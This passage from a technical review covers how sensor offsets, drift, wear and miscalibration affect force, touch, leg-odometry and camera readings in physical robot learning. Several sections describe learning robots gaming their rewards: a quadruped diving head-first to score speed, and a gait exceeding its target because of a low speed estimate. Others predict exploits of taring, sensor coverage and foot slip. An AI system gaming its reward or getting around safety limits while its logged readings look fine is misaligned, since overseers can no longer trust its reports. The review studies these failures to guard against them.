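A zero set in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon, so some systems keep updating it. Nadeau, Rogel Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Continuous Force-Torque Sensor Bias Estimation*, describe a Kalman filter for this. Its measurement equation is

W = Dθ + b + noise

Here W is the sensor's reading (three forces and three torques) and b is the offset. (Nadeau and colleagues write b with the opposite sign, as the amount to add to the reading.) θ is a list of ten numbers that describe the gripper's mass, centre of mass and mass distribution. D is a matrix computed from the sensor's motion, which a separate filter estimates from the joint readings. The product Dθ is the load the gripper itself puts on the sensor, so W − Dθ is a noisy measurement of the offset.

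The filter tracks the offset and its rate of drift, ḃ, which it assumes to be nearly constant. Each update has two steps:

- predict: b = previous b + ḃ × (time since the last reading)
- correct: new b = predicted b + K × (W − Dθ − predicted b)

The gain K sets how far one reading moves the estimate. It is large when the prediction is uncertain and small when the sensor is noisy. The correction step also updates the drift rate.

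The method assumes that the gripper's mass and the rest of θ are known exactly. If the gripper picks up a 200 g object and nobody updates θ, the filter gradually adds the object's weight, about 2 N, to the offset. The equation also has no term for contact, so the filter gradually adds the force of a steady press too. With K fixed at 0.01 and the drift rate ignored, a constant 5 N press would shift the offset by about 3.2 N after 100 readings. In that respect, continuous estimation can be worse than taring, because a robot could corrupt the zero at any time, not just when a program sets it. Nadeau and colleagues report no test results for the method, so there is no measurement of how much this matters in practice.

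Shaker and Erden's program has the same weakness. They warn that if contact occurs before the estimates have settled, the program will count the contact force as weight and offset. They therefore start with nothing touching the instrument, then pause the updates whenever the reading differs from the prediction by more than a set threshold. This stops a hard press from changing the zero. But if the threshold were 2 N, a steady 1 N press would never pause the updates, and the program would slowly absorb it into the estimates. In their equations, each new reading counts for less as readings accumulate, so a late press would move the offset only slowly, but the estimate would also be slow to follow real drift.

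### Taring only when another sensor shows no contact

Pausing updates to the zero when the measured force is high relies on the same sensor that is being corrected. If the zero is already 5 N off, the reading used to decide when to pause is off by the same amount. Detecting contact with a different sensor is safer.

In *Contact-Aware Impedance Controller for Robot-Assisted Ultrasound Imaging*, Arefin and Tiryaki (2026) used a physical Franka arm to press an ultrasound probe onto a block of agar gel, and detected contact from the ultrasound image without using the force reading. The image is dark in air and brightens when the probe touches the gel. Their program adds up the brightness in each column of the image and registers contact if the brightest column exceeds a threshold.

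While the image shows no contact, the program stores the latest 1,000 force readings, which cover one second. When an image first shows contact, the program discards the most recent 400 readings and averages the other 600 to set the zero. It discards the 400 because images arrive only about nine times a second, so the probe may have been touching the gel for a tenth of a second or more before the image shows it. After contact ends, the program waits briefly before storing readings again.

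In the taring illustration, this rule would have excluded the 5 N press from the zero, so the later 12 N contact would have read 12 N and exceeded the limit. The rule fails, though, when the contact detector misses a contact. If the arm pressed the side of the probe's housing against a table, the sensor would register a force while the image stayed dark, and the program would store those readings as free air.

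As the robot rolled the probe over the gel, the peak force fell from 31.6 N with a standard controller to 20.1 N with the new one, according to a separate sensor under the gel. Arefin and Tiryaki tested the taring rule only together with another change, tracking the point of contact along the curved probe, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rule contributed. The forces they tared were estimates from the arm's joint torques rather than readings from a wrist sensor, although the same logic applies to both. The controller was written by hand, so the experiment didn't test whether a learner would find ways around the rule.

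### When a force limit teaches gentleness

Robots that learn by trial and error often have a force limit, and exceeding it ends the attempt. Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, used one on ten physical Sawyer arms that learned to stack a red object on a blue one. An attempt lasted up to 20 seconds but ended early if the wrist sensor registered more than 20 N. The main reward was based on the tracked positions of the objects and the gripper, so the limit worked by stopping the robot from earning more reward in that attempt.

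In one of the five object sets, the blue object sometimes had to be tipped over before anything would stay on top of it. The robot did this by pushing it against the edge of the basket, which is easy to do too hard. Lampe and colleagues trained policies for this set with and without force and torque readings from the wrist and joints, keeping everything else the same:

| Outcome on this object set | Without force readings | With force readings |
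|---|---|---|
| Success | 43% | 78% |
| Ended early by the force limit | 30.2% | 5.6% |
| Other failures | 26.8% | 16.4% |

(The last row is what remains if every attempt that ended early counts as a failure.)

Both policies trained under the same force limit, but only one received force readings showing how close it was to that limit. In a low-resolution image, a gripper pushing with 2 N looks much like one pushing with 18 N, so a policy that relies on images has to act the same way in both cases. A policy with force readings can push harder at 2 N and back off at 18 N. Other failures also fell, which suggests that the readings helped with stacking as well as with staying under the limit.

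The force limit still depends on the sensor's zero point. If an offset made the sensor read 5 N low, the arm could press with almost 25 N before the attempt ended. Lampe and colleagues do not report this happening, and because the policy used the same readings to handle the objects, corrupting them would also have made it worse at that task.

### When a force penalty teaches avoidance

A force penalty can also stop a robot from learning the task at all. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a five-fingered Shadow hand, first in simulation and then on hardware, to press a block with more than 5 N. Success earned 1 point. They penalised sudden increases in force at the fingertips instead of force itself. If the force rises by m newtons in one time step, the penalty is

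m × (1 − 1/(1 + exp(2(m − 2))))

The penalty for jumping from 0 to 5 N in one step is 4.99 points, while the total penalty for five steps of 1 N is 0.60. The net score is 0.40 for pressing gradually, -3.99 for pressing abruptly and 0 for doing nothing, so a gentle press is the best of the three.

The simulated hand never learned to press gently when it trained on only the task reward and the penalty. Its early random movements hit the block hard and lost points, so it learned to avoid all contact before discovering that pressing could earn reward. This unintended result shows how strongly a force penalty can push a policy away from anything that triggers the sensor, though it isn't sensor exploitation, because the readings were accurate. The physical hand also failed to learn the task with this reward.

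Huang and colleagues fixed this by adding a curiosity bonus based on the penalty. A second network learns to predict the penalty for each action, and the policy gets extra reward when the prediction is poor, provided the penalty is small. This encourages the policy to try light touches while still discouraging hard ones. With this bonus, both the simulated and the physical hand learned to press the block gently. They also learned a version of the task in which the block counted as broken if the force rose by more than 3 N in one step.

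When touch sensors cover only part of a robot, it can avoid a force penalty by making contact with the uncovered parts. The Shadow hand had touch sensors on its fingertips but not on its knuckles. This didn't matter for Huang and colleagues' task, which required pressing with a fingertip. But if the reward were for moving the block to a target, with a camera checking its position, the hand could shove the block hard with its knuckles and incur no penalty. Training would favour keeping the sensors away from the block, and the recorded forces would be low however hard the hand pushed.

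A wrist sensor covers the gripper better, because any outside force on the gripper passes through the wrist. But it misses contact further up the arm and can't measure how hard the gripper squeezes. When two fingers squeeze an object, their forces are equal and opposite, so they cancel before they reach the wrist. To avoid crushing a fragile object, the robot needs sensors on its fingers.

### Readings too high to count

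Above a force sensor's range, the reading stops rising or becomes unreliable. If a sensor tops out at 20 N, a penalty based on its reading is the same for a 50 N press as for a 20 N one, so training with that penalty doesn't favor the softer press. Discarding extreme readings makes the problem worse, because pressing harder can then remove the penalty.

*DexSkin* (Wistreich, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a reward on a physical Franka arm that may have this flaw. DexSkin is a soft artificial skin with 60 sensing points per finger, which measure pressure through changes in electrical capacitance. The task was to pick up a blueberry and carry it without damaging it. A policy trained on human demonstrations tended to crush the berries, so Wistreich and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adjust its grip. The program first filtered out readings above 0.35, because they came from fingers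 bumping the plate. Then, for each sensing point, the reward subtracted the square of the amount by which the reading exceeded 0.1.

If the program treats a filtered reading as zero, the penalty at one sensing point behaves like this:

| Reading | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.34 | 0.058 |
| 0.36 | 0 |

A harder squeeze could therefore receive a smaller penalty than a moderate one. The person supervising the training gave a penalty of 10 for failed grasps and dropped berries but none for crushed ones, so nothing else in the reward would have offset that smaller penalty.

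Wistreich and colleagues report no such exploit, and the trained policy became gentler. It left 60% of real blueberries fully intact over 20 trials, compared with 20% for the original policy. The average pressure on real berries also fell, from 3.36 to 1.92 kPa. Those readings came from the same skin that supplied the reward, so the condition of the berries is better evidence. The exploit likely did not appear because the learned adjustment could change each grip command by at most 20%, and because a hard squeeze would probably leave some neighbouring points between 0.1 and 0.35, where the reward still penalises them. A safer rule would cap high readings at 0.35 instead of dropping them, and use the arm's height to recognise contact with the plate.

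None of these studies reports a physical robot learning to tamper with a force or touch sensor. The taring, coverage and overload exploits described here are predictions based on how sensor readings determine rewards. They are plausible, but none of the studies was designed to test whether a learner would find them.

### Drift, wear and replacement

Touch sensors sit where the robot does its work, so they wear out faster than most other sensors. Wistreich and colleagues pressed one DexSkin sensing point 500 times over eight hours, with up to 11 N of force. By the end, its reading at full load had drifted by 2.1% and its reading at rest by 1.7%. The drift was small, but 500 presses is few compared with robot training. In the first stage of the stacking study, each arm made about 33,000 attempts.

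Replacing the skin caused much larger errors than this wear did. Wistreich and colleagues trained a policy, again from demonstrations, to turn a pen upright in the gripper by touch. After the robot had done so, a person turned the pen back, and the robot had to notice and correct it. They then changed the skin without retraining the policy:

| Skin on the fingers | Success without calibration | Success with calibration |
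|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 20 of 20 | not needed |
| Same pair, left and right swapped | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| New pair from another batch | 5 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Calibration involved putting each finger in a small air chamber, raising the pressure and fitting a curve to the response of every sensing point. This takes about three minutes and converts the new skin's readings to the old skin's scale. It recovered most of the lost performance. A reward based on the skin's readings would have the same problem as the policy, because a fixed threshold such as 0.1 can correspond to a different pressure on a new skin.

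Wear can also change a sensor's sensitivity, which taring doesn't fix. *Tactus* (Guan, Granberry and colleagues, 2026) describes a touch-sensing glove that people wear while recording demonstrations for robots. After more than 15 hours of forceful use, the readings at rest had drifted on two of the three gloves tested, which taring could correct. But the gloves' full range of readings also shrank by about 3% each time someone put one on and took it off, probably because the fabric stretched. If that continued for ten sessions, a 10 N press would read about 7.4 N, even after taring.

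To correct for this, the wearer presses a fingertip on a reference sensor at the start of each session, and a program scales all the glove's readings to match. This reduced the typical force error from 2.5–5.2 N to 1.5–1.8 N. The remaining error was 28% to 41% of the force, so a tight force limit based on such a glove would be unreliable.

Guan and colleagues also found that bending the hand without touching anything produces false touch readings, because it stretches the sensors. The largest false signal was 0.17 times the signal from a real 3 N press for their own glove, and 0.43 and 2.13 times for two commercial gloves. A robot hand with a similar skin and a reward for touching an object could collect some of that reward by curling its fingers without touching the object.

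Soft robot hands use stretch to measure their own shape. In *KineSoft* (Yoo, Francis and colleagues, 2025), a physical three-fingered hand has twelve strips of conductive rubber inside its silicone fingers. A strip's electrical resistance rises with the square of its length, so a 21% increase in resistance means it has stretched by 10%. However, the readings also depend on what is bending the finger. A person bending it by hand produces different signals than the hand's own tendons do, even when the intended shape is the same. In 20 attempts at unscrewing a bottle, a policy based on reproducing the raw strain readings from human demonstrations never succeeded, while one based on the estimated shape of the fingers succeeded 17 times.

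Yoo and colleagues observed that the rubber's signal also takes some time to settle after a quick stretch, because of creep (continued slow stretching under load) and hysteresis (a reading that depends on earlier movements as well as the current shape). If a program computed a reward from these strips right after a fast movement, the score would depend partly on how the finger reached its position. Waiting for the signal to settle would reduce that error, but every attempt would take longer.

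## Speed and position estimates that a gait can inflate

Robots that learn to walk usually earn reward for moving forward. In a laboratory, an external system can measure how far the body has moved. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, describe a physical four-legged robot that learns to walk in about an hour while an overhead webcam tracks printed markers. The reward at each step is

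r = (p − p′) · u

where p is the robot's position, p′ is its position one step earlier, and u is an arrow of length 1 in the direction it should go. Until that direction changes, the rewards add up to the net distance travelled along it. Spinning the legs on the spot therefore earns nothing, and neither does rocking back and forth.

But the robot can only learn where the webcam can see it. *A Walk in the Park* trained a physical Unitree A1 quadruped on a lawn, a hiking trail and a thick layer of bark. Its initial indoor experiments took the reward from HTC Vive, a virtual-reality tracking system, but this wasn't viable outdoors. The researchers switched to a speed estimate from the robot's own sensors, which works anywhere but depends on how the robot moves.

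### How leg movement becomes a speed reading

*Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* describes the type of estimator used on the A1, a Kalman filter with the same two steps as the one for force-sensor offsets, where K is again the gain:

- predict: v = previous v + acceleration × (time since the last reading)
- correct: new v = predicted v + K × (v_leg − predicted v)

The first step integrates the accelerometer's readings, so small errors build up. The second step uses the legs to correct them. When a foot's contact sensor triggers, the program assumes that the foot is stationary. If the joints are sweeping a stationary foot backwards at 0.5 m/s relative to the body, the body must be moving forward at 0.5 m/s, and this is v_leg.

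The assumption fails when the foot slips. Suppose a leg sweeps back at 0.5 m/s on a slippery floor while the body advances at only 0.1 m/s. The foot is sliding backwards at 0.4 m/s, but the estimator calculates a body speed of 0.5 m/s from the leg's motion. The joint sensors are accurate, so the whole error comes from the assumption. The accelerometer can't correct it because acceleration is zero at any steady speed. With K = 0.1, an estimate that starts at the correct 0.1 m/s rises to 0.36 m/s after ten corrections and 0.45 m/s after twenty.

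Under a speed reward like the HoneyBadger's, with a target of 0.5 m/s, the slipping gait would earn 1 per step instead of the 0.6 that matches its actual speed. A gait that grips the floor and moves at 0.3 m/s would earn 0.8. Training would then reinforce the slipping gait, even though it covers a third of the distance.

Engineers who design these estimators know that foot slip causes errors. *Dynamic Locomotion on Slippery Ground* (2019), which tested a slip detector on the physical ANYmal quadruped, notes that common estimators suffer from assuming the foot doesn't slip. *Legged Robot State Estimation in Slippery Environments Using Invariant Extended Kalman Filter* (2021) makes the same point and tests its own filter on a physical biped. According to *VILENS* (2021), estimators typically treat the foot as stationary apart from random noise. That suits occasional small slips in any direction,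 but a foot that slides backwards at every step produces an error in the same direction each time.

Slip is also hard to measure from inside the robot. *Attention-Based Neural-Augmented Kalman Filter for Legged Robot State Estimation* (2026) computes a slip level from how fast a foot in contact moves over the ground, but it calculates that speed using the body's estimated speed. In the illustration, once the body estimate reaches 0.5 m/s, the sliding foot appears stationary and the slip signal vanishes. It is therefore better to catch the slip early, and some filters reject leg readings that differ too much from the prediction. *Adaptive Invariant Extended Kalman Filter for Legged Robot State Estimation* (2025) tested such a rule together with an adaptive noise setting. The speed error stayed fairly low in fast movements where the conventional filter's error grew substantially.

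All of this work treats slip as a nuisance caused by the ground, but a policy that is rewarded based on the estimate could also learn to cause slip.

### The quadruped that dived onto its head

In early runs on the physical A1, the reward depended on speed along the robot's forward axis, which runs from tail to nose and tilts with the body. A robot pitched 30° nose-down and dropping at 1 m/s, with no horizontal motion, has a speed of 1 × sin 30° = 0.5 m/s along that axis. The robot learned to exploit this, which led to the head-first dive mentioned earlier.

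The researchers fixed this by projecting the velocity onto the ground plane. The drop in the example then scores 0 if the program projects the robot's whole velocity. Projecting only the part along the forward axis would still leave 0.5 × cos 30° = 0.43 m/s. The researchers also ended an attempt once the robot rolled or pitched more than 30°, which limits how long a fall can earn reward.

The robot dived because the reward was based on a badly chosen quantity, speed along the robot's own forward axis. The robot really was moving fast along that axis, so the dive would have received just as high a reward with a perfect sensor. It was therefore reward hacking but not sensor exploitation.

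Separately, the researchers found that the onboard estimator was much less accurate than the virtual-reality tracker and systematically read too low. The robot's measured rewards were therefore very different from those in simulation, but it still learned to walk in about 20 minutes in all four runs on flat ground.

The reward also had to account for people moving the robot. Whenever the program detected no foot contacts, it treated the robot as lifted and gave a reward of 0. This rule prevents the robot from earning reward while someone carries it, but it also gives 0 to any part of a stride with all four feet in the air.

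### When the estimate reads low

By 2025, training had become faster, but speed measurement had improved much less. The HoneyBadger's estimator also underestimates its speed, and Bohlinger and colleagues left better speed estimation to future work.

Without contact sensors, the estimator averages the speeds implied by all four legs, including those in the air. A foot swinging forward looks like a stationary foot under a body moving backwards, which lowers the average. This probably also makes the slip exploit harder, because a foot that slides back has to come forward again, and the return stroke lowers the average too. An estimator with contact sensors is more accurate but may be easier to exploit in this way, because it ignores the return stroke if the foot is in the air and so would count the whole slide as forward motion.

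*On-robot Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (Kinzel, 2024), a master's thesis on the same physical robot, reports that the estimator "vastly underestimates" speed, so Kinzel judged the gaits from video. The estimated speed rose only slightly during training even as the robot's walking improved, and the total reward depended mostly on how long each attempt lasted. This is partly because the main reward term is 1 − v̄/(2v̄) = 0.5 at a speed of 0, so a robot that stands still collects half the maximum at every step.

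The low readings also affected which gait the robot learned. The target was 0.25 m/s, and the reward's main term was highest between 0.25 and 0.5 m/s. With the best policy, the robot actually walked at about 0.65 m/s, and reached 0.85 m/s over distances of about a metre. At a true speed of 0.65 m/s, the main term should have been 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. If the estimator read, for example, half the true speed, the term would have been 1. Kinzel attributes the fast gait to the learner receiving slightly higher rewards at higher speeds, even though the robot was already above the target.

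The learner arguably discovered a way to exploit a sensor on a physical robot. The robot scored well at a speed that would have scored poorly with an accurate sensor. This did no harm here because the experimenters were glad to have a fast robot. Bohlinger and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, 0.85 m/s is the fastest gait a quadruped has learned on hardware within a few minutes. But if 0.5 m/s had been a safety limit, training would have pushed the robot past it while the logged speed stayed within it.

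Early policies also made the HoneyBadger's legs jitter, which made the speed estimate inaccurate, so Bohlinger and colleagues smoothed the joint commands with a filter. Starting with easy directions and adding harder ones as the robot improved had helped one of their controllers in simulation. They dropped this approach on hardware because the speed estimate was too noisy and drifted too much to show when the robot had mastered a direction.

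One of their runs looks a bit like the slip exploit, which from outside would appear as lots of leg movement with almost no progress. A policy trained with an older algorithm jumped heavily with its front legs, fell 43 times during training, and then travelled about half a metre in 40 seconds. But Kinzel, Bohlinger and colleagues attribute this result to harsh movement and poor grip, and they don't suggest that the estimator was rewarding the behaviour.

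A third physical robot, the biped in *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024), also moved faster than its estimator indicated when running at more than 3 m/s. The researchers checked this by dividing the distance it had run by the time taken. When an estimator underestimates speed during fast gaits, a robot rewarded for speed gains nothing by making the error larger. Slipping to inflate the estimate therefore remains a prediction, with no known example on hardware. It is most plausible for robots that have contact sensors and train on slippery ground, such as the A1 on the lawn, where *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* reports that the feet slipped.

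### Paying only for fresh measurements

Newer work puts explicit safeguards into the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026; not the group behind the robot-learning survey) taught a physical NAO humanoid to dribble a ball into a goal. The whole reward comes from onboard estimates of the robot's and ball's positions, and the ball often leaves the camera's view.

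The robot earns reward for approaching the ball, facing it and moving it towards the goal, but only if it has tracked the ball throughout the step. With this rule alone, the robot could look away whenever the ball was rolling away from the goal, to avoid losing points for each step it watched. To prevent this, a second rule applies a penalty whenever the ball is out of sight, rising to 0.5 points per step after half a second. The program also caps the reward for approaching and facing the ball, so that a single bad estimate can't add much.

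The largest reward, 10 points for a goal, has less protection. The program uses the ball's estimated position to determine whether a goal has occurred, and the formula doesn't apply the fresh-tracking condition to this bonus. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can produce false goals, and they count real goals separately when they evaluate the robot. This keeps false goals from inflating their reported results, but training could still reward a false goal.

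The robot scored its first goal after 10 minutes and succeeded on every test attempt after 30 minutes. A policy without memory, trained for the same time, never succeeded. Both policies trained with the same reward, so the comparison shows the value of remembering where the ball was but not what the safeguards contributed.

### Sensor failures built into simulated robots

Opryshko and colleagues built the opposite kind of error, where the sensor reads high, into two standard simulated robots. The Ant has four legs, and the HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. Both normally earn reward for forward speed. The experimenters added a large bonus that appears only under certain conditions:

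| | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Total contact force above 400 and forward speed above 3.5 | Front tip below a height of −0.23 and forward speed above 6 |
| Bonus | 10 × the contact force | 1 for each millimetre that the tip is below zero |
| Modelled on | Accelerometers overloaded by hard footfalls | Optical-flow sensor too close to the ground |

A hard footfall can inflate a speed estimate if it exceeds the accelerometer's range, because the sensor then records only part of the braking but all of the longer, weaker push-off. Suppose the footfall decelerates the body at 300 m/s² for a thousandth of a second, which removes 0.3 m/s, and the leg then pushes off at 3 m/s² for a tenth of a second, which restores it. An accelerometer that can't read above 150 m/s² records only half the braking, so the estimate rises by 0.15 m/s with every stride while the true speed stays the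 same. A gait with a gentle landing and a violent push would lower the estimate instead.

An optical-flow sensor points a camera at the ground and measures how fast the surface moves across the image. The closer the ground is, the faster it moves across the image, so a program multiplies this rate by the robot's height to get the speed. If the height sensor can't read below 0.2 m and the robot crouches to 0.1 m, the program uses twice the true height and reports twice the true speed. Opryshko and colleagues describe this failure and the accelerometer failure in general terms and do not name a robot that learned to exploit either.

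The bonuses are much larger than these failures would justify. On the Ant, the smallest possible bonus is about 4,000 per step, while the ordinary speed reward at the trigger speed is 3.5. On the HalfCheetah, the bonus is at least 230, compared with 6. The bonus is also added directly to the reward and doesn't change any speed estimate that the policy uses, so the robot can still sense its own movement accurately. The tasks are therefore a good test of whether a learner avoids exploiting a strong incentive, which is what Opryshko and colleagues needed for evaluating their learning method. They provide little evidence of how strong the incentive from a real overloaded sensor would be.

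Random movement rarely sets off either trigger, because the robot must first be running fast. A standard learning algorithm still found the bonuses and pursued them. On the Ant, its true score, which excludes the bonus, was lower than that of the same algorithm trained without the bonus. Opryshko and colleagues suggest that chasing high contact forces is brittle and doesn't produce a stable gait.

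### Training with a position estimate that is wrong

A drifting estimate can cause trouble even when it doesn't affect the reward, because the policy acts on the estimate. In *From Festival Video to the Stage*, Shehata (2026) trained a policy in simulation to perform a 43-second Japanese festival dance, then ran it on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid. The reward in simulation depended on how closely the robot followed the reference movements.

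Simulators usually add random noise to the readings a policy receives, with a new zero-mean sample at every step. These errors cancel out over time, so a policy trained this way still relies on its estimated position. On a real robot, the estimate can be wrong in the same direction for minutes. The policy then makes the robot step sideways to correct an error that exists only in the estimate, and the robot may fall over.

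Shehata's remedy was to add an offset that stayed the same for a whole attempt and changed between attempts. It moved the estimated position by up to 0.15 m in either direction and also shifted the estimated orientation and speed. Because this error doesn't average out, the policy learns to rely less on these readings. The next version of the policy continued training from the previous one with this change:

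| | Ordinary noise | With constant offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward in simulation | 40.3 | 35.4 |
| Position error in simulation | 0.13 m | 0.52–0.62 m |
| On the physical robot | Two full routines on a foam mat, with a person steadying it | 22 seconds on a hard floor without a safety rope |

The new policy had learned not to chase its estimated position, which made it score worse in simulation but do better on the real robot. But the hardware evidence is thin. Shehata's log shows only a handful of trials, the two policies danced on different floors, and foam made every version unstable. The new policy had also trained for longer.

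The offsets corrupt the policy's observations, while the simulator still computes the reward from the true state. This trains a policy to cope with a bad estimate, but it wouldn't protect a robot like the A1 or the HoneyBadger, whose reward comes from the estimate itself.

Other researchers have included the estimator in training. The biped study recommends running the real robot's inaccurate estimator inside the simulation, so that the policy learns with the readings it will actually get. In *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022), a policy and a learned estimator did better when they trained together in simulation than when they trained one after the other. The researchers hypothesize that the policy learned to avoid states where the estimator was unreliable. Such avoidance is the opposite of sensor exploitation, and one would expect it when the policy uses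 the estimate but the reward does not.

Shehata turned off the offsets for later versions of the dance, which succeeded mainly because of changes to the choreography. In one of them, the robot danced for 9.7 minutes without a rope but finished about 1.5 m behind where it had started. The same policy had drifted less three months earlier. Shehata thinks the most likely cause is a change in the calibration of the robot's joints and motion sensors, but has not confirmed it.

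## Camera and arm calibration: drift and self-recalibration

Before a robot arm can reach for a cup in a camera image, a program has to convert the cup's pixels into a position relative to the robot, using two sets of stored numbers. The lens (intrinsic) calibration contains the focal length, the centre of the image and the distortion of the lens, which the program uses to convert each pixel into a line of sight. The hand-eye (extrinsic) calibration contains the camera's position and orientation relative to the robot, which the program uses to place that line of sight in the robot's coordinates.

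If the camera's stored orientation is wrong by 2°, an object 0.6 m away appears 0.6 × tan 2° = 0.021 m, or 2.1 cm, from its true position. The error also affects the reward if a program computes it from the distance between the gripper, located from the joint angles, and the cup, located by the camera. A gripper at the cup's apparent position then scores higher than one at its true position, so training teaches the robot to miss the cup.

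### The equation behind hand-eye calibration

To calibrate a camera on the robot's wrist, a person traditionally puts a checkerboard on the table and moves the arm through a series of poses while the camera photographs the board. For any two of these poses,

AX = XB

- A is the gripper's movement from the first pose to the second, computed from the joint angles.
- B is the camera's movement between the same two poses, computed from the images of the board.
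- X is the unknown, the camera's position and orientation relative to the gripper. It stays the same because the two are bolted together.

Each symbol stands for a rotation plus a shift. Both sides of the equation convert a point's position relative to the camera in the second pose into its position relative to the gripper in the first pose. The left side uses the arm's movement, and the right side uses the camera's. Solving for X requires several movements that turn the gripper about different axes. For a camera fixed beside the robot, the board is attached to the gripper, and an equation of the same form gives the camera's position relative to the robot's base.

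The method assumes that X is constant, which is true only until something shifts. *AnchorHEC* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists remounting, vibration and movement of a fixed camera as reasons to recalibrate. *EgoSteer* (2026) adds maintenance, wear and collisions, and notes that people sometimes discover the error only after collecting their data.

Heat can also cause drift. Ali, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCap*, measured drift in a six-camera hat that people wear to record demonstrations for robots. Heat and mechanical stress during use had rotated the cameras relative to one another by 0.2° to 1.1°, enough to shift depth estimates by 1 to 2 cm at the distance of the wearer's hands. *Ego-1K* (2026), which describes another camera rig, reports that lens movements alone can rotate a view by 0.1° to 0.2° and that focal length changes with temperature.

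The clocks of the camera and the arm can also drift apart. *SyncHeC* (2026) estimates the delay between them along with the camera's pose, and recommends recalibrating if the delay changes by more than 20 ms. A gripper moving at 0.5 m/s travels 1 cm in that time. Correcting for the delay raised the success rate on real manipulation tasks by 8.1 percentage points.

None of these reports describes a learned policy causing the drift. But collisions, vibration and wear depend on how a robot moves, so a policy could cause them.

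### How much a disturbed setup costs

In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how trained policies perform when the hardware changes but the task stays the same. They tested nine vision-language-action models, policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. All tests ran in simulation on one type of arm. They introduced eleven kinds of disturbance, one at a time, at five severities, and ran 500 attempts for each combination of disturbance, severity and set of tasks.

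Across the eight models that ran every set of tasks, the success rate was 0.932 with undisturbed hardware. It fell to 0.914 at the lowest severity, 0.767 at the middle one and 0.509 at the highest. These are the results at the middle severity:

| Disturbance | Size | Visible in the images? | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera moved around the workspace | 20° | Yes | 0.448 |
| Scene camera turned in place | 10° | Yes | 0.596 |
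| Robot base moved and turned | 5 cm, 10° | Yes | 0.692 |
| Hand-eye error | 10° | No | 0.752 |
| Different lens | 8° of view | Yes | 0.777 |
| Control rate changed from 20 Hz | 50 Hz | No | 0.786 |
| Table raised or lowered | 4 cm | Yes | 0.846 |
| Gripper pads worn or oversized | 15% | Only close up | 0.846 |
| Wrist camera shifted | 4°, 10 mm | Yes | 0.890 |
| Movements too strong or too weak | 20% | No | 0.908 |
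| Noise in the reported arm position | 10 mm, 2° | No | 0.931 |

A disturbance counts as visible if it changes at least one camera image while the arm and objects stay where they are. Cui and colleagues simulated the hand-eye error by rotating every commanded movement about the vertical axis. At the highest severity, 25°, the success rate fell to 0.279, the lowest of the eleven disturbances. When the experimenters replayed human demonstrations with the opposite rotation applied to the commands, the demonstrations succeeded about as often as on undisturbed hardware, so the tasks were still possible.

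The smallest hand-eye error in the benchmark is 2°, larger than any drift Ali and colleagues measured. This suggests that ordinary warming and handling would barely affect these policies' performance on tasks like these, and that bumps and remounting are the greater danger. The policies were not learning during the tests, so the results show how a bad calibration affects performance, but not whether a policy would learn to exploit one.

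### Why training on altered images did not help

Two of the tested models, OpenVLA-OFT and OFT-Plus, have the same architecture, but OFT-Plus had further training on altered scenes, including changed camera views. The extra training raised the average success rate across all five severities from 0.701 to 0.867 when the scene camera was turned and from 0.590 to 0.787 when it was moved. The training did not cover hand-eye errors, and with those the averages were 0.673 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.663 for OFT-Plus. The two models also differed by at most 0.02 on the other disturbances outside that training, including a shifted wrist camera.

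Turning the camera changes the image but not the correct arm movement, so a network trained on varied images learns to ignore the viewpoint. A hand-eye error changes the correct command but leaves the first image identical to the one from undisturbed hardware. Varying the images cannot teach a network which command to give, because the error shows only in how the arm moves afterwards. In a pilot experiment, Cui and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations replayed with randomly placed cameras. The model handled some camera changes better, but it did no better with disturbances that don't show in the first image.

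The form of the commands seems to matter more. Most of the models output relative movements, such as "1 cm forward". With a 10° error, eight such movements planned from one image end 1.4 cm from the intended point. X-VLA outputs a target position instead. If the target is 10 cm away, the first move ends 1.7 cm from it, and a second move towards the same target reduces the gap to 0.3 cm. X-VLA's success rate averaged 0.968 over hand-eye errors from 2° to 25°, compared with 0.976 on undisturbed hardware. X-VLA was also trained on different data from the other models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the commands.

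Errors in the arm's own calibration can be just as hard to notice. In tests by Cui and colleagues, noise in the arm position reported to the policy had almost no effect, because most of the models locate the arm by sight. But when the controller that drives the joints received 2 cm of noise, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on one set of tasks fell to 0.470, compared with 0.960 when only the policy received the noise. A faulty joint sensor would normally affect both the policy and the controller.

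A robot can also measure the error directly. In *Self-Calibrating Vision-Agent-Action* (Hwang, Seo and Won, 2026), simulated arms made small test movements before starting work. A program recorded how far the gripper moved in response to each command and located the camera by tracking the fingertips. With the commands rotated by 90°, the system completed 19 of 20 tasks after calibrating and none with the old calibration. Across three changed setups, it completed 50 of 60 tasks after calibrating and 22 with the old calibration. The calibration never used task success as a signal, which is relevant to the discussion of exploitation below.

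### How HECK calibrates a camera from the robot's own body

A checkerboard works because its shape is known. A robot's shape is known too, since its joint angles and a 3D model determine where every point on its surface is. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard No More*, use the robot itself as the target in a method called HECK (hand-eye calibration from kinematics). It needs a fixed depth camera, which records the distance to each point in view, and a correct lens calibration. It works as follows:

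1. **Find the robot.** The arm moves, and the program marks where the depth changes over the first three images. It then proposes 648 candidate camera poses that would put the robot there, covering 324 orientations.
2. **Render and compare.** For each candidate, the program renders the depth image that a camera in that pose would record with the arm at its measured joint angles. A network compares this with the real image and adjusts the candidate to improve the match.
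3. **Score.** One score measures how well the rendered and observed depths agree. The other comes from a second network, which copes better with missing depth readings.
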